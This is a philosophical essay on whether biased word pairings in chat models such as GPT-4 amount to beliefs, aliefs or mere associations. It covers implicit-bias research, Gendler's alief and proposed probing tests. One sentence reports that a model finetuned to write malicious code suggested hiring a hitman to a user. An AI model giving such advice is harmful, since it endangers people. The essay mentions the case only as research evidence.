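# Do a Language Model's Learned Associations Count as Beliefs, Aliefs or Patchy Endorsements?

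## The question and the background it needs

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. It learns to predict from an enormous body of human writing, and in doing so it picks up associations from that writing, such as Paris with France, doctors with hospitals, men with offices and women with homes. Some of these associations shape a model's answer to one prompt and vanish or reverse in the next. Philosophers who study prejudice have argued for years about roughly similar states in people, which guide what a person does without matching what the person sincerely says, and have proposed several names for them. The question is whether any of those names fits what a language model has learned.

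Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested eight chat models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. They report that GPT-4 overwhelmingly disagrees with blunt statements such as "women are bad at managing people". In another test, the model gets fourteen words, half about family life (wedding, parents, home) and half about work (office, salary, career), and has to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each. *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, Jessica's post on a Columbia University statistics blog, gives the typical reply, in which home goes to Julia and career goes to Ben. In a third test, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a young married couple running one workshop on weddings and one on management, and says who should lead which. GPT-4 tends to give Ben the management workshop.

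What state lies behind that pairing? Perhaps GPT-4 believes that men make better managers, and training has only taught it to deny this. Perhaps there is nothing there except a link between words, the way "salt" brings up "pepper", and no claim about anybody. There is a more deflationary answer too. Somebody who hands you office words, family words and the names Julia and Ben has pretty clearly set a stereotype puzzle, and solving the puzzle commits you to nothing. (The workshop question is harder to wave away like this, since it asks for a recommendation about two particular people.)

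Bai and colleagues ran their tests between December 2023 and May 2024, on models that developers have since replaced. Tests can show how often newer models do the same. Deciding what to call the state when it occurs is a separate problem that requires some background from computer science and psychology.

### How a language model works

The pieces of text that a model handles are tokens. A token is often a whole short word and sometimes a fragment of a longer one. Given a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_t$, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one:

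$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

The software around the model then picks one token, usually at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the calculation again on the longer sequence. This affects how to read the Julia and Ben results, because one model might give "Ben" a probability of 0.55 after "career" and another 0.99, and a single reply from each could be identical.

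The model's weights and context determine the probabilities. The weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training sets and that stay fixed while people use the model. The context is the text the model is currently processing, including the developer's instructions and the earlier part of the conversation. Ordinary conversation changes only the context. If a user points out that Julia has run a company for ten years, and the model's next answers favour Julia, the argument has affected those answers through the context, and a new conversation starts without it (unless the product saves notes and puts them back in). Anything the model has learned in a lasting way is stored in the weights, but people can observe its effect on behaviour only in a particular context.

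Training comes in stages. In pretraining, developers start from random weights, run the model over a vast amount of text, and keep adjusting the weights so that the token which really came next would have received a higher probability. With $\theta$ standing for the weights, they minimise the average of

$$-\log p_\theta(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

over the whole collection. Truth doesn't appear in this formula. A good guess about the next token lowers the number equally whether the text is an encyclopedia, a novel or a rant, although knowing facts helps a great deal with the guessing.

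A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into a chat assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, then often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare candidate replies and further training makes the preferred kind more probable. All eight models that Bai and colleagues tested had gone through post-training. Finetuning is any further training that changes the weights of an already trained model. It includes post-training, but researchers also use it to add or remove a particular fact.

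Jessica thinks finetuning mostly changes how a model responds to prompts that resemble the finetuning data, so the older patterns return on other prompts. If so, the polite denial about women managers and the pairing of Ben with the office come from different stages of training. That would explain the conflict, but it's a hypothesis. Bai and colleagues suggest instead that training on human feedback, which consists of comparisons between replies, may have strengthened the biases that appear when a model has to choose between two people. They acknowledge that they have no evidence on the mechanism.

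Evidence on mechanisms has to come from inside the model. Between the incoming tokens and the outgoing probabilities lie many layers of arithmetic, and the intermediate numbers that they produce are the model's activations. Activations differ from weights in that they change with every new text. A researcher with access to them can train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read some piece of information from them. To look for truth, for instance, the researcher runs the model on a few thousand statements with known answers and records the activations $h$ at one layer. The next step is to fit a vector $w$ and a number $b$ so that

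$$\sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

comes out near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. The test is then whether the probe also sorts statements that played no part in the fitting. If it does, the activations carry information that separates true statements from false ones in that sample. Whether the model uses that information is a further question, and answering it takes an intervention: change the activations and see if the output changes. Outsiders can't do any of this with a closed model like GPT-4, which is one reason why Bai and colleagues worked from its written answers.

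### Implicit attitudes and how psychologists measure them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) has a human counterpart to the GPT-4 case. Frank believes, and sincerely says, that women and men are equally suited for careers outside the home. Yet he distrusts feedback from female co-workers and hires men over equally qualified women. His explicit attitude is the one he reports when asked. Researchers infer his implicit attitude from indirect measures, such as how fast he sorts words, and it may conflict with what he says.

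The best-known of these measures is the Implicit Association Test, or IAT, which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*, introduced. Words appear one at a time on a screen, and the participant sorts each as fast as possible with a left or a right key. In a version about gender and careers, the five steps go like this:

1. Female names go left, male names go right.
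2. Family words go left, career words go right.
3. Both tasks run together. Female names and family words share the left key; male names and career words share the right.
4. The names swap sides, so that male names go left and female names go right.
5. Both tasks run together again with the swap in place. Male names now share a key with family words, and female names share one with career words.

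The score comes from comparing step 3 with step 5. The other steps introduce the categories and the key assignments, and some participants do the two combined tasks in the opposite order. "Business" takes the right key both times, but that key also means "male" in step 3 and "female" in step 5. People respond faster and make fewer mistakes when the categories that share a key already go together in their minds. If Frank is typical, he will be quicker in step 3.

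Greenwald and colleagues first tried the method on an uncontroversial comparison between flowers and insects. People responded faster when flowers shared a key with pleasant words than when insects did. The researchers then found the same kind of gap, favoring White names over Black names, among White participants who described themselves as unprejudiced.

It's easy to read too much into such a score. Implicit and explicit measures correlate only weakly, at about 0.2 to 0.25 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, partly because studies often compare measures of different things. The score also doesn't isolate one process. Elderly people show more racial bias on the IAT than younger people do, which could reflect stronger preferences or less control over their responses. In *A Patchier Picture Still*, Stammers (2017) cites an estimate from critics of the test that it predicts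 about 2.5 per cent of the variance in discriminatory behaviour. She adds that small effects can accumulate over the lifetime of someone who repeatedly experiences them.

"Implicit" need not mean "unconscious" either. An influential early definition described implicit attitudes as traces of experience that people fail to identify by introspection, but later findings cast doubt on this.

The word test for language models uses the IAT's material but doesn't measure response times. In a standard model, one step of calculation takes the same amount of arithmetic whether it yields "Ben" or "Julia", so speed wouldn't be a good measure of the link's strength. Bai and colleagues count the model's choices instead. This makes their test more like a survey question about "Darnell" than an IAT, because the answer is explicit and the researcher has to infer only the attitude towards the group. Bai and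 colleagues caution against comparing model scores with human ones.

### Why philosophers looked for new categories

Philosophers took up the Implicit Association Test (IAT) in the late 2000s, as a participant recalls in Daily Nous' *Implicit Attitudes, Science, and Philosophy*. They were interested in discordance, a conflict between what someone asserts and what the rest of the person's behaviour suggests. Albahari (2013), in *Alief or belief?*, asks whether we should match a person's beliefs to what she sincerely endorses or to what she does and feels. Eric Schwitzgebel's example in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* is Juliet, a White philosopher who sincerely professes that all races are equally intelligent but whose spontaneous reactions tend to conflict with that claim. Each simple answer has a problem. If sincere endorsement determines belief, then belief no longer explains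 much of what Juliet does, and if behaviour determines it, she is wrong about her own mind every time she reaffirms the claim.

In *Alief and Belief*, Gendler (2007) argued that the ordinary explanations don't account for some cases where people act against their beliefs. Her first case is the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway about 4,000 feet above the canyon floor. Visitors step onto it and freeze. They aren't trying to deceive anyone. Self-deception doesn't fit either, because they readily affirm that the glass will hold. If they really doubted it, they wouldn't have stepped onto the walkway. They also haven't forgotten that it is safe, because they can hesitate while vividly thinking so. Gendler concluded that something else operates alongside the belief, and she named it alief.

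Gendler rules out other explanations for the Skywalk visitor, but ruling them out for GPT-4 needs a separate argument. Post-training made egalitarian replies more probable because people preferred them. It is therefore a serious possibility that a chat model's avowal doesn't express a belief at all, though this seems implausible for the Skywalk visitor.

Belief, in the standard philosophical sense, is the attitude of taking something to be true. It doesn't require solemn conviction or, according to the entry on belief in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, active reflection. Most of what people believe is mundane and not on their minds at any given moment. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes belief by its role in reasoning and action. On this working definition, a belief is a state of taking something to be true that typically responds to evidence, combines with other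 beliefs in inference, and guides action together with desires. For example, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and believes there is one inside. Every part of this definition comes in degrees, and some philosophers cite delusions to argue that beliefs need not respond to evidence.

The rival labels can have a sentence each for now.

- An alief is a cluster of linked representation, feeling and readiness to act, which the way things appear sets off regardless of what the subject accepts as true.
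- A patchy endorsement, the philosopher Neil Levy's term in a post on the blog Brains, *Implicit attitudes and moral responsibility*, is a state with content that can be true or false, like a belief's, but which responds to evidence and enters inference too unevenly to be a belief.
- A mere association is a link by which activating one concept makes another more active, with no information about how the two relate.

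This report uses "learned association" as a neutral term for the things to be classified, which are any regular connections between contents that a model acquired in training. The same model may hold learned associations of different kinds. For example, the association between Paris and France may need a different label from the one between Ben and the office.

### Why the label matters

If the pairing of Ben with the office expresses a belief, then GPT-4 holds a view about women and management, and its denials misreport that view. If the pairing is only an association, it contains no view to report and is no reason to ask what the model "really thinks."

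Which label is right also affects what we should expect to change the pairing. On the standard psychological picture, as Stammers describes it, one piece of information can revise a state with propositional structure (one that represents how things relate, and so can be true or false). An association changes only through repeated experience of the two things apart, or of one of them with something else. So a good argument should change a belief but not an association. This prediction has to be applied more carefully to a model than to Frank, because an argument enters the model's context, while retraining changes its weights. A model may stop pairing Ben with the office in response to an argument, then pair them again in the next day's conversation. It would then be unclear whether the argument changed the state or only masked it temporarily.

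The answer also affects how we criticize a model. People call Frank prejudiced, and perhaps a hypocrite, and it is easy to say similar things about a chat model. Levy doubts that our intuitions about blame are reliable even for Frank. He argues that they evolved or developed to track beliefs and desires, and that they go wrong when something else gives an action its character. A hiring tool that steers every Julia away from management does the same harm whatever we call its associations. But calling it "hypocritical" or "dishonest" presupposes that it has beliefs, and if it has none, the complaint belongs with the people who built and deployed it.

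None of this requires deciding whether language models are conscious. Bai and colleagues likewise note that an indirect measure doesn't assess whether the state it picks up is conscious, in a model or in a human. We can leave consciousness out of the discussion unless an account of belief requires it, or unless the state is described as occurring in the brain of a conscious subject, as Gendler describes alief.

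## Association, and whether learning from co-occurrence leaves only associations

Psychologists usually describe human implicit biases as associations, and people often describe what language models learn the same way. Mandelbaum (2014), in *Attitude, Inference, Association*, argues that this description conflates three different things.

- Associative learning is a way of acquiring a state, through repeated pairings or through reward and punishment.
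- Associative structure is a way for a state to be built, as a bare link between two concepts or between a concept and a good or bad feeling.
- Associative processing is a way of getting from one thought to the next. One thought brings up another because the two have usually gone together, and not because either is a reason for the other.

Mandelbaum claims that you can't infer any of these from another without further evidence. Someone who always goes to the pub at ten may think "it's 10 p.m." and then "I should go to the pub". Only habit connects the two thoughts, but each is a complete proposition. Taste aversion shows that an associative structure can form without repeated pairing, since a single bout of food poisoning can put a person off a dish. Mandelbaum illustrates the opposite case, in which associative learning produces propositions, with a probably apocryphal story about the behaviourist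 B. F. Skinner, whose students shuffled their papers whenever he wrote on the right side of the board. If this conditioning worked, it could have left Skinner with two linked propositions, one about where on the board he was writing and the other that his students were restless. Stammers gives a more everyday example, in which a person sees one green-leaved tree after another and concludes that trees are green.

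An association, unlike a proposition, doesn't specify how the things it links are related. People recognise "butter" as an English word faster when they have just seen "bread" than when they have just seen "window" or "doctor". The usual explanation is that bread and butter occur together so often that activating one concept makes the other more active. Stammers contrasts this kind of link with the proposition "Dan loves George". If we also know that Dan has bought a birthday present for the only person he loves, it follows that he has bought one for George. Nothing follows from a bare link between Dan and George, which would be the same if George loved Dan or if Dan owed George money, and can't be false in any of these cases.

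### A test for associative structure

We can't directly observe how an implicit attitude is structured. Mandelbaum proposes to find out by trying to change it, since experience can undo an association but argument can't. The experience may be extinction, in which one of the linked things keeps appearing without the other, or counterconditioning, in which it keeps appearing with something that has the opposite emotional charge. If a bell makes you hungry because it used to ring at dinner time, hearing it many times without dinner might help, but a good argument against being hungry won't. So if an argument does change an implicit attitude, the attitude isn't an associative structure.

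The test works in only one direction, because an attitude that survives a good argument could still be a belief. People often keep beliefs despite the evidence against them.

Mandelbaum thinks human implicit attitudes pass the test and are unconscious beliefs. On this view Frank, who sincerely says he believes in equality but still hires men, has an unconscious belief along the lines of "men are better at this job", not just a link between men and work. The evidence comes from experiments by several groups of psychologists.

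In one experiment, by Briñol and colleagues, participants read a case for hiring more African American professors at their university. Half read strong arguments that the university would get more and better professors without higher tuition, and that classes would shrink by a quarter. The other half read weak arguments, such as that the university would look trendy. The two texts mentioned African American professors equally often and in positive terms, so they should have had the same effect on an association. On a race IAT afterwards, those who had read the strong arguments showed more positive attitudes towards African Americans. Mandelbaum reports the same pattern for vegetables, where learning about their vitamins improved people's scores but learning that they look pretty at weddings did not.

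Gawronski and colleagues tested whether implicit attitudes follow the rule that my enemy's enemy is my friend. Participants saw a photograph of a stranger, A, with statements that were all positive or all negative. They then learned whether A liked or disliked a second stranger, B, and a priming task measured their implicit attitudes to both. A purely associative process can only add the good and bad feelings associated with B, which gives $a + r$, where $a$ is $+1$ if the participant has learned to like A and $-1$ if not, and $r$ is $+1$ if A likes B and $-1$ if not. Someone who reasons about the relation should arrive at $a \times r$.

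| Participant's feeling about A | A's feeling about B | Adding: $a + r$ | Reasoning: $a \times r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| likes A | likes B | +2 | +1 |
| likes A | dislikes B | 0 | −1 |
| dislikes A | likes B | 0 | −1 |
| dislikes A | dislikes B | −2 | +1 |

The two accounts differ most in the bottom row, where participants came to like B. Mandelbaum argues that an associative process that blocked the bad feeling wouldn't explain this, because it would leave B neutral. Participants also disliked B when a disliked A liked B, where adding predicts a roughly neutral attitude. However, a second experiment by the same group didn't find the pattern when participants learned who liked whom before they learned what A was like. Mandelbaum replies that even one clear case needs explaining, which is fair, but the second result does suggest that people don't reliably make the inference.

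Mandelbaum also relies heavily on experiments in *Easier Done Than Undone*, in which Gregg, Seibt and Banaji (2006) invented two tribes, the Niffites and the Luupites. One group of participants went through 240 trials in which words like "benevolent" or "barbaric" flashed up before the tribes' names. Another read a story in which one tribe massacred the other. A third only had to suppose that one tribe was peaceful and civilised and the other violent and savage. All three groups then showed an implicit preference for the tribe presented as good, and the researchers found no reliable difference in the size of that preference. Mandelbaum asks how an associationist could explain why 240 pairings had no more effect than a sentence or two. Part of the answer may be that the experiment could easily have missed a difference, since the analysis included only 32 schoolgirls after 14 others were excluded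 for mixing up the tribes.

In the follow-up, 67 students first learned to prefer one of two other tribes through the story and the pairings together. Some then supposed that the Niffites and Luupites were equivalent to those tribes, while the rest repeated the training with the new names. Supposing this was again enough to produce a preference.

I think a bigger problem with using these two experiments is that they show how a preference forms, while the test is about how one changes. By Mandelbaum's own account, an associative structure can form after a single experience, as taste aversions do. When Gregg and colleagues tried to reverse the new preferences, the self-reported ones reversed readily, but the implicit ones resisted both supposition and further training. Mandelbaum points out that supposing the opposite at least weakened the implicit preferences, whereas counterconditioning did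 nothing. This difference counts somewhat against the associative view, but it gives little support to unconscious belief.

Other findings are just as mixed. Rydell (2006) found that implicit attitudes changed slowly and steadily as contrary information piled up, as one would expect of associations. But Mandelbaum cites an experiment by Cone and Ferguson in which participants read 100 statements about a fictional person, all positive or all negative, and then one statement of the opposite kind. If they thought the last statement revealed a lot about the person's character, their implicit attitude flipped to match it. *The Long-Term Effects of New Evidence on Implicit Impressions of Other People* also describes rapid change when new evidence is believable and diagnostic, although the effects of earlier interventions often wore off within hours or days.

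An associationist also has a way out. Participants may reason consciously that B is probably all right, and then store only a good feeling about B. Reasoning would have produced the association without being part of it. This could explain the results with strangers and tribes. It's harder to apply to Briñol's experiment, where the attitudes existed beforehand, though strong arguments may have prompted readers to think up further good things about Black professors, which would amount to extra pairings. So the evidence makes it likely that some implicit attitudes respond to what information means, without proving that they are propositions. (Levy accepts that they have propositional structure but thinks they respond too patchily to be beliefs.)

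### From word statistics to "only associations"

The corresponding argument about language models can be set out in five steps.

1. Pretraining adjusts a model's weights only to improve its prediction of the next token.
2. All that text offers for this purpose is statistics about which words occur with which.
3. So a model acquires everything it learns in pretraining by associative learning.
4. Whatever a system acquires by associative learning has associative structure.
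5. So pretraining leaves a model with associations and no beliefs.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, discuss two well-known arguments related to this one. Emily Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot", which stitches word forms together according to how they combine, without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan wrote that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences. He allowed that it stores knowledge, but only as an encyclopedia does.

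Step 1 is true of pretraining. Step 2 depends on what counts as statistics. A simple measure of how strongly two words $a$ and $b$ go together compares how often they occur near each other with how often they would by chance:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b) = \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

If we count occurrences regardless of order, "Dan loves George" and "George loves Dan" raise this number for the two names by the same amount. Like the bread and butter link, it doesn't show how the two are related, so it can't show who loves whom. But a language model estimates the probability of the next token given all the preceding text, in order. After "Dan loves George, who does not love him back. The one with the broken heart is", the next word should be "Dan". If we swap the names, it should be "George", even though the passage contains the same words. A model that kept track of who loves whom would predict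 this kind of text better than one that only counted pairs.

Statistics can also connect words that rarely appear together. The linguist Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, gives the example of *Les Misérables* and Thermopylae. Few texts mention both, but each often occurs with the word "outnumbered", so a model can learn the connection between two doomed stands against larger forces. He thinks language models get their power from abstractions of this kind, built on top of one another.

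If "which words occur with which" covers all of this, step 2 is reasonable, and we can grant step 3 as well. Step 4 is then the inference that Mandelbaum rejects. Skinner and the person looking at trees are counterexamples to it as a general rule, so anyone who applies it to language models needs evidence about language models. Pointing out that a neural network is only weighted connections isn't enough. Mandelbaum notes that such a network could in principle implement propositional structures, just as somebody who thinks the brain works by association can still think that people have beliefs.

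A gap in the argument doesn't show that its conclusion is false. Levinstein and Herrmann offer a positive reason to doubt it, which is that telling truth from falsehood may be a good way to predict text. They compare a model to an investor who wants only profit. In decision theory, she should choose the action $A$ with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(A) = \sum_s P(s)\, U(A, s)$$

Here $U(A,s)$ is how much she gains from the action if the world is in state $s$, and $P(s)$ is how likely she thinks that state is. Everything she cares about is in $U$, but to pursue profit she still needs $P$, her beliefs about how firms will do. Similarly, something inside the model may track truth even though training targets prediction.

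The reply establishes only a possibility, as Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge. They cite models from evolutionary theory in which accurate beliefs bring no advantage, or in which forming no beliefs at all is better, and they conclude that the question is largely empirical. Text is also a strange environment for learning what's true. To predict a flat-earther's next sentence, it helps to know what flat-earthers write rather than the shape of the Earth. Levinstein and Herrmann also concede that a sceptic could accept that a model tracks something like truth and still deny that its internal states can be true or false.

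*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, 2024) gives more direct evidence about what models learn when they are finetuned on new facts in a limited amount of text. They tend to learn which words go together, which is enough for simple questions but doesn't carry over well to reasoning. Under other conditions they learn what Zhang calls "factual associations", which they can use freely in reasoning and which are therefore closer to propositions than to associations as defined here. Models store co-occurrence knowledge in the middle layers of the network and factual associations in the lower layers.

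Zhang got more usable facts by training models on text that implies a fact instead of stating it. Presumably a model can predict an explicit statement from the pairing of two names alone, and implicit text removes that shortcut. If Zhang is right, step 4 is false for language models, because learning from text can leave either kind of structure. But the finding also partly supports the associationist, since with plain statements and few examples, the models tended to learn word co-occurrence.

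### Resnik's case that bias is built in

Resnik credits language models with more than Bender or Shanahan do. He says it would be shocking if a system that models human text this well failed to capture important parts of the human thinking behind it. But he objects that much of this thinking is prejudiced, and that training gives a model no way to distinguish the prejudiced parts from the rest.

Resnik considers three statements that he takes to be true of nurses in America today: they work in healthcare, they will probably wear blue on the job, and they will probably wear a dress to a formal event. The first is part of what "nurse" means, so it is a contradiction to call someone a nurse and deny that they work in healthcare. The other two just happen to be true. There's no harm in using blue clothing to guess who is a nurse, but it would be wrong to assume at a party that the woman in a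 dress is more likely to be a nurse than the man in a suit. In the training text, "nurse" occurs more often with "hospital" than with "theater", and more often with "she" and "her" than with other pronouns. Both are frequencies, and Resnik argues that a model trained to reproduce frequencies has no basis for treating them differently.

Resnik's argument is serious, but it doesn't show that models have only associations. Each of the three statements is a proposition, and a model could represent all of them with full propositional structure, draw inferences from them, and still have no marker for which one is a definition and which one it shouldn't use to judge a stranger. The argument does give reason to doubt that better structure would reduce prejudice. If Resnik is right, the pairing of Ben with the office could be a belief and be just as biased.

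Resnik also expects the bias to survive post-training. Developers who use human feedback typically penalise the model for moving too far from its pretrained version, because otherwise it can drift into gibberish that scores well. That penalty also preserves the structure containing the bias they are trying to reduce. Resnik admits he has no proof that models fail to encode the distinctions he cares about, but he insists that asking a model to explain them wouldn't settle the matter, since its answer to a direct question needn't reflect what drives its other outputs.

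### Mandelbaum's test on a language model

Suppose that a model, asked to pair "career" with a name, gives "Ben" a probability of 0.9. We then put one sentence into the context, saying that Julia runs a company while Ben stays at home with the children, and the probability of "Ben" drops to 0.1. Resnik's first rough definition of bias gives a way to measure how much has happened:

$$B = \frac{1}{D\big(P(o \mid a)\,\|\,P(o)\big)}$$

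$P(o)$ is the distribution over outputs before the new information, $P(o \mid a)$ is the distribution given the information $a$, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. The bias is larger when the information changes the distribution less. Suppose there are two possible outputs. With natural logarithms, if the probability of one falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the divergence is about 1.76 and the bias is 0.57. If it falls only to 0.85, the divergence is about 0.012 and the bias is 82. These probabilities are invented, but large changes are easy to get in practice. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that a model can base its response on anything in the prompt, and even on what the prompt leaves out. Resnik accepts that the right prompt can produce less biased answers.

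A single sentence seems to change what the model predicts, though it couldn't change an association. But the sentence also puts "Julia" close to "company", and that alone might make "Julia" more likely. Briñol controlled for this by giving both groups the same positive mentions, and we can do something similar with two sentences that use the same words. One says that Julia runs the company Ben used to run, and the other says that Ben runs the company Julia used to run. If the model gives the director's office to the right person both times, and still does so when we rephrase each sentence to mention the other person first, then closeness between words is a poor explanation. Another good test would use the strangers A and B, with invented names that the model can't have met in training.

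Passing such tests would show that the model doesn't process its context purely by association. But we still wouldn't know how the weights store the original link between Ben and the office, since the new sentence may only have outweighed that link.

The result is the opposite for the weights themselves. No argument in an ordinary conversation changes them, and developers usually need many training examples to do so. This looks a lot like extinction and counterconditioning, but it doesn't show that the weights hold only associations. Neither an excellent argument nor a terrible one changes the weights in ordinary use, and that would be so even if they stored perfectly structured propositions. Frank is different, because a good argument can at least leave a trace in his memory, even if his attitude drifts back within days.

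We also can't infer much about the structure of what a model has learned from the number of examples it needed, because training changes the weights in small steps whatever it is teaching, including that Paris is the capital of France. The results of training don't always look like stronger or weaker associations between particular pairs, either. Resnik describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues finetuned models to write malicious computer code. When a user told one of the resulting models that she'd had enough of her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman.

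A better way to test what the weights store is to change them and look for consequences. One could finetune a model on text about Julia taking over the company, then ask it who has to approve the budget in a new conversation that doesn't mention the takeover. If the model answers Julia, and the training text never mentioned a budget near her name, the stored state supports at least one inference. Zhang's results suggest that the outcome will depend on how the text presented the fact, in which case the same weights could hold one fact as a proposition and another as a link between words.

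## Alief: Gendler's definition and whether a language model could meet it

An alief makes a visitor freeze on the Skywalk. Gendler roughly words its content as "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!" The visitor also has aliefs on his back porch, but nobody notices them because they prompt him to act as he already intended.

Gendler provisionally defines a typical, or "paradigmatic", alief as a mental state whose representational, affective (feeling) and behavioural contents are linked by association. Some feature of the person's surroundings, body or mind activates these contents, whether or not the person is aware of it. An alief can be occurrent, meaning active now, or dispositional, meaning ready to be activated.

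### What the clauses mean

Philosophers usually reserve "content" for what a state represents. Gendler uses the word more loosely, so that the visitor's fear and his urge to step back are part of the content too. Alief is then a relation between four things,

$$\text{Alieves}(S, R, A, B)$$

where $S$ is the subject, $R$ the representation, $A$ the affect and $B$ the behaviour. On the Skywalk, $R$ is the look of a cliff edge, $A$ is fear and $B$ is retreat. She admits to wavering between this and a simpler version in which a person just alieves $R$. It's tempting to say that the visitor "alieves that the glass is dangerous", and she sometimes does, but she regards this as loose talk.

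The representation may be of an object, a concept or a whole situation, and Gendler leaves open whether it has propositional structure. The behavioural part is a readiness to move. The sight of the drop prepares the visitor's muscles to back away, which makes him more likely to do so, but he may still walk forward.

"Associatively linked" means that the parts tend to become active together because of what the person or her ancestors have been through. Nagel (2011), in *Gendler on alief*, thinks the parts also form a causal sequence, in which the sight of the drop produces the anxiety and the anxiety contributes to the hesitation.

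The visitor's alief is occurrent while he stands on the glass. It was dispositional on the bus there, since the sight of the drop would have set it off. Gendler adds in a footnote that the encounter mustn't create the disposition. If the Skywalk gave someone a new fear of heights, he didn't have the alief on the bus.

An alief need not involve danger. Some people set their watch five minutes fast to avoid being late. They know the watch is wrong and could easily subtract the five minutes, but seeing the hands still makes them feel rushed and gets them moving.

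### Why alief is neither belief nor imagination

Gendler has several reasons for saying that the visitor believes the glass is safe. He says it is, he is willing to step onto it, he would bet on it, and he reaches the same conclusion when he reasons from his other beliefs. His trembling and hesitation are the only responses that don't fit this belief.

The philosopher H. H. Price had earlier described people who avoid walking under ladders but forget about the bad luck when they are late for a train. He called their state a half-belief, which a person throws off when circumstances change. Gendler doubts that half-belief explains the Skywalk case. She imagines a glass bridge over a deep chasm, with her child in danger on the far side. She would cross it, as certain that the glass would hold her as if the drop were five feet, but she would still shudder.

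Gendler distinguishes alief from both belief and imagination, though imagination seems the better candidate because we can imagine a fall while knowing that we won't have one. Her argument against imagination depends on David Velleman's notion of acceptance. To accept a proposition, in his sense, is to regard it as true in some way, either in earnest, as in belief, or for a game or a daydream. Belief and imagination both involve acceptance, but she argues that alief doesn't.

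Her evidence is a pair of experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues. In the first, from 1986, participants watched someone pour sugar into two bottles, then chose which bottle to label "sugar" and which to label "sodium cyanide". They were reluctant to eat sugar from the bottle marked cyanide. This doesn't yet rule out imagination, because a participant might be picturing cyanide in the bottle.

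In the follow-up, four years later, the experimenter opened a box of cane sugar, poured some into each of two bottles and told participants what it was. One label now read "sucrose, table sugar". The other read "not sodium cyanide, not poison", with a red skull and crossbones also preceded by the word "not". Participants again put the labels on as they liked. The experimenter then added sugar from each bottle to a separate cup of red soft drink. Participants were less reluctant to drink from the cup with the "not sodium cyanide" sugar than in the first study, but still considerably reluctant.

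Nobody in this experiment believed the cup contained cyanide, and the label prompted them to imagine that it didn't. Gendler concludes that the word "cyanide" set off the wariness by itself, even with "not" in front of it.

Glüer and Wikforss (2013), in *Aiming at Truth*, reply that Gendler confuses what triggers the alief with what the alief represents. Although the label says that there is no cyanide, the mental state it triggers might still represent the bottle as containing cyanide, and the participant might accept that in some part of her mind. This reply seems right as far as the experiment goes. The experiment shows that a word can cause wariness even when it is negated, but it doesn't rule out this kind of acceptance.

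Gendler also argues more generally that an association can be triggered whatever attitude you take to its trigger, so two phrases you know to be equivalent can trigger different aliefs. "Not poison" may put you off where "safe to consume" doesn't, even while you are thinking about their equivalence. She calls this hyperopacity. She says imagination shouldn't behave this way, because if you recognise that two descriptions are equivalent, imagining one means imagining the other. According to Thompson's *Believe It or Not* (2016), Gendler has since accepted that the idea needs more work before it can be used to distinguish alief from other states.

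Gendler also contrasts alief with belief and imagination. People give up a belief when they learn it is false, but the Skywalk visitor may keep trembling however much he learns about the strength of the glass. Alieving danger conflicts with believing you are safe in a way that imagining a fall doesn't, because a person would function better if her reactions matched her beliefs. We also can't stop alieving just by deciding to, whereas we can imagine more or less at will.

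### The definition applied to a language model

The table compares the Skywalk visitor with a chat model that writes "Ben" after office words.

| Part of the definition | Skywalk visitor | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | The look of a cliff edge | Activations that carry information about the names and the kind of work |
| Feeling | Fear | Nothing known to qualify |
| Behaviour | Muscles ready to step back | A higher probability for "Ben", but no muscles |
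| Associative link | Drop, fear and retreat become active together | Links between representations, with no feeling to link them to |
| Trigger | The sight of the drop | Words in the context |
| Dispositional form | How he would react on the glass | Weights that favour the pairing when suitable words appear |
| Occurrent form | His reaction while he stands there | Activations while the model processes those words |

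The last two rows fit surprisingly well, and the restriction in Gendler's footnote is useful here too. If a user sets up a story in which Ben runs the office, the model will then treat him as the boss, but the prompt created that tendency rather than revealing an alief already in the weights.

The representation row isn't a serious obstacle, because Gendler asks for so little. Triggering by surface cues is too easily satisfied to separate aliefs from beliefs by itself, since everything a language model does starts from the words in its context, including its answer that Paris is the capital of France. A more useful test is whether the cue still works when the context makes clear that it is misleading, as the word "cyanide" did for Rozin's participants.

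We could try a version of his experiment in text. In a story, somebody pours sugar from one packet into two jars and tosses a coin to decide which jar gets which label. One label reads "sugar" and the other "not poison". The model then has to say which jar she should use for her tea. If we run the story with the labels both ways round, we can calculate

$$h = p(\text{left} \mid \text{``not poison'' on right}) - p(\text{left} \mid \text{``not poison'' on left})$$

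If the labels make no difference, $h$ is zero. As an invented example, if the model picks the left jar with a probability of 0.7 when "not poison" is on the right and 0.3 when that label is on the left, $h$ is 0.4. We would also try "safe to eat", which means nearly the same, and "not flour", which is just as odd a label but names nothing dangerous. If the model avoided only "not poison", the word "poison" would be the likely cause.

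A positive result would still be hard to interpret. Rozin's participants were reluctant to drink, whereas the model is giving advice, and recommending the jar that won't make anyone uneasy is sensible. The model's training data may also include descriptions of the original experiment. Even if we ruled out both explanations, we would have found a response to a word which doesn't depend on accepting any claim and has no feeling attached.

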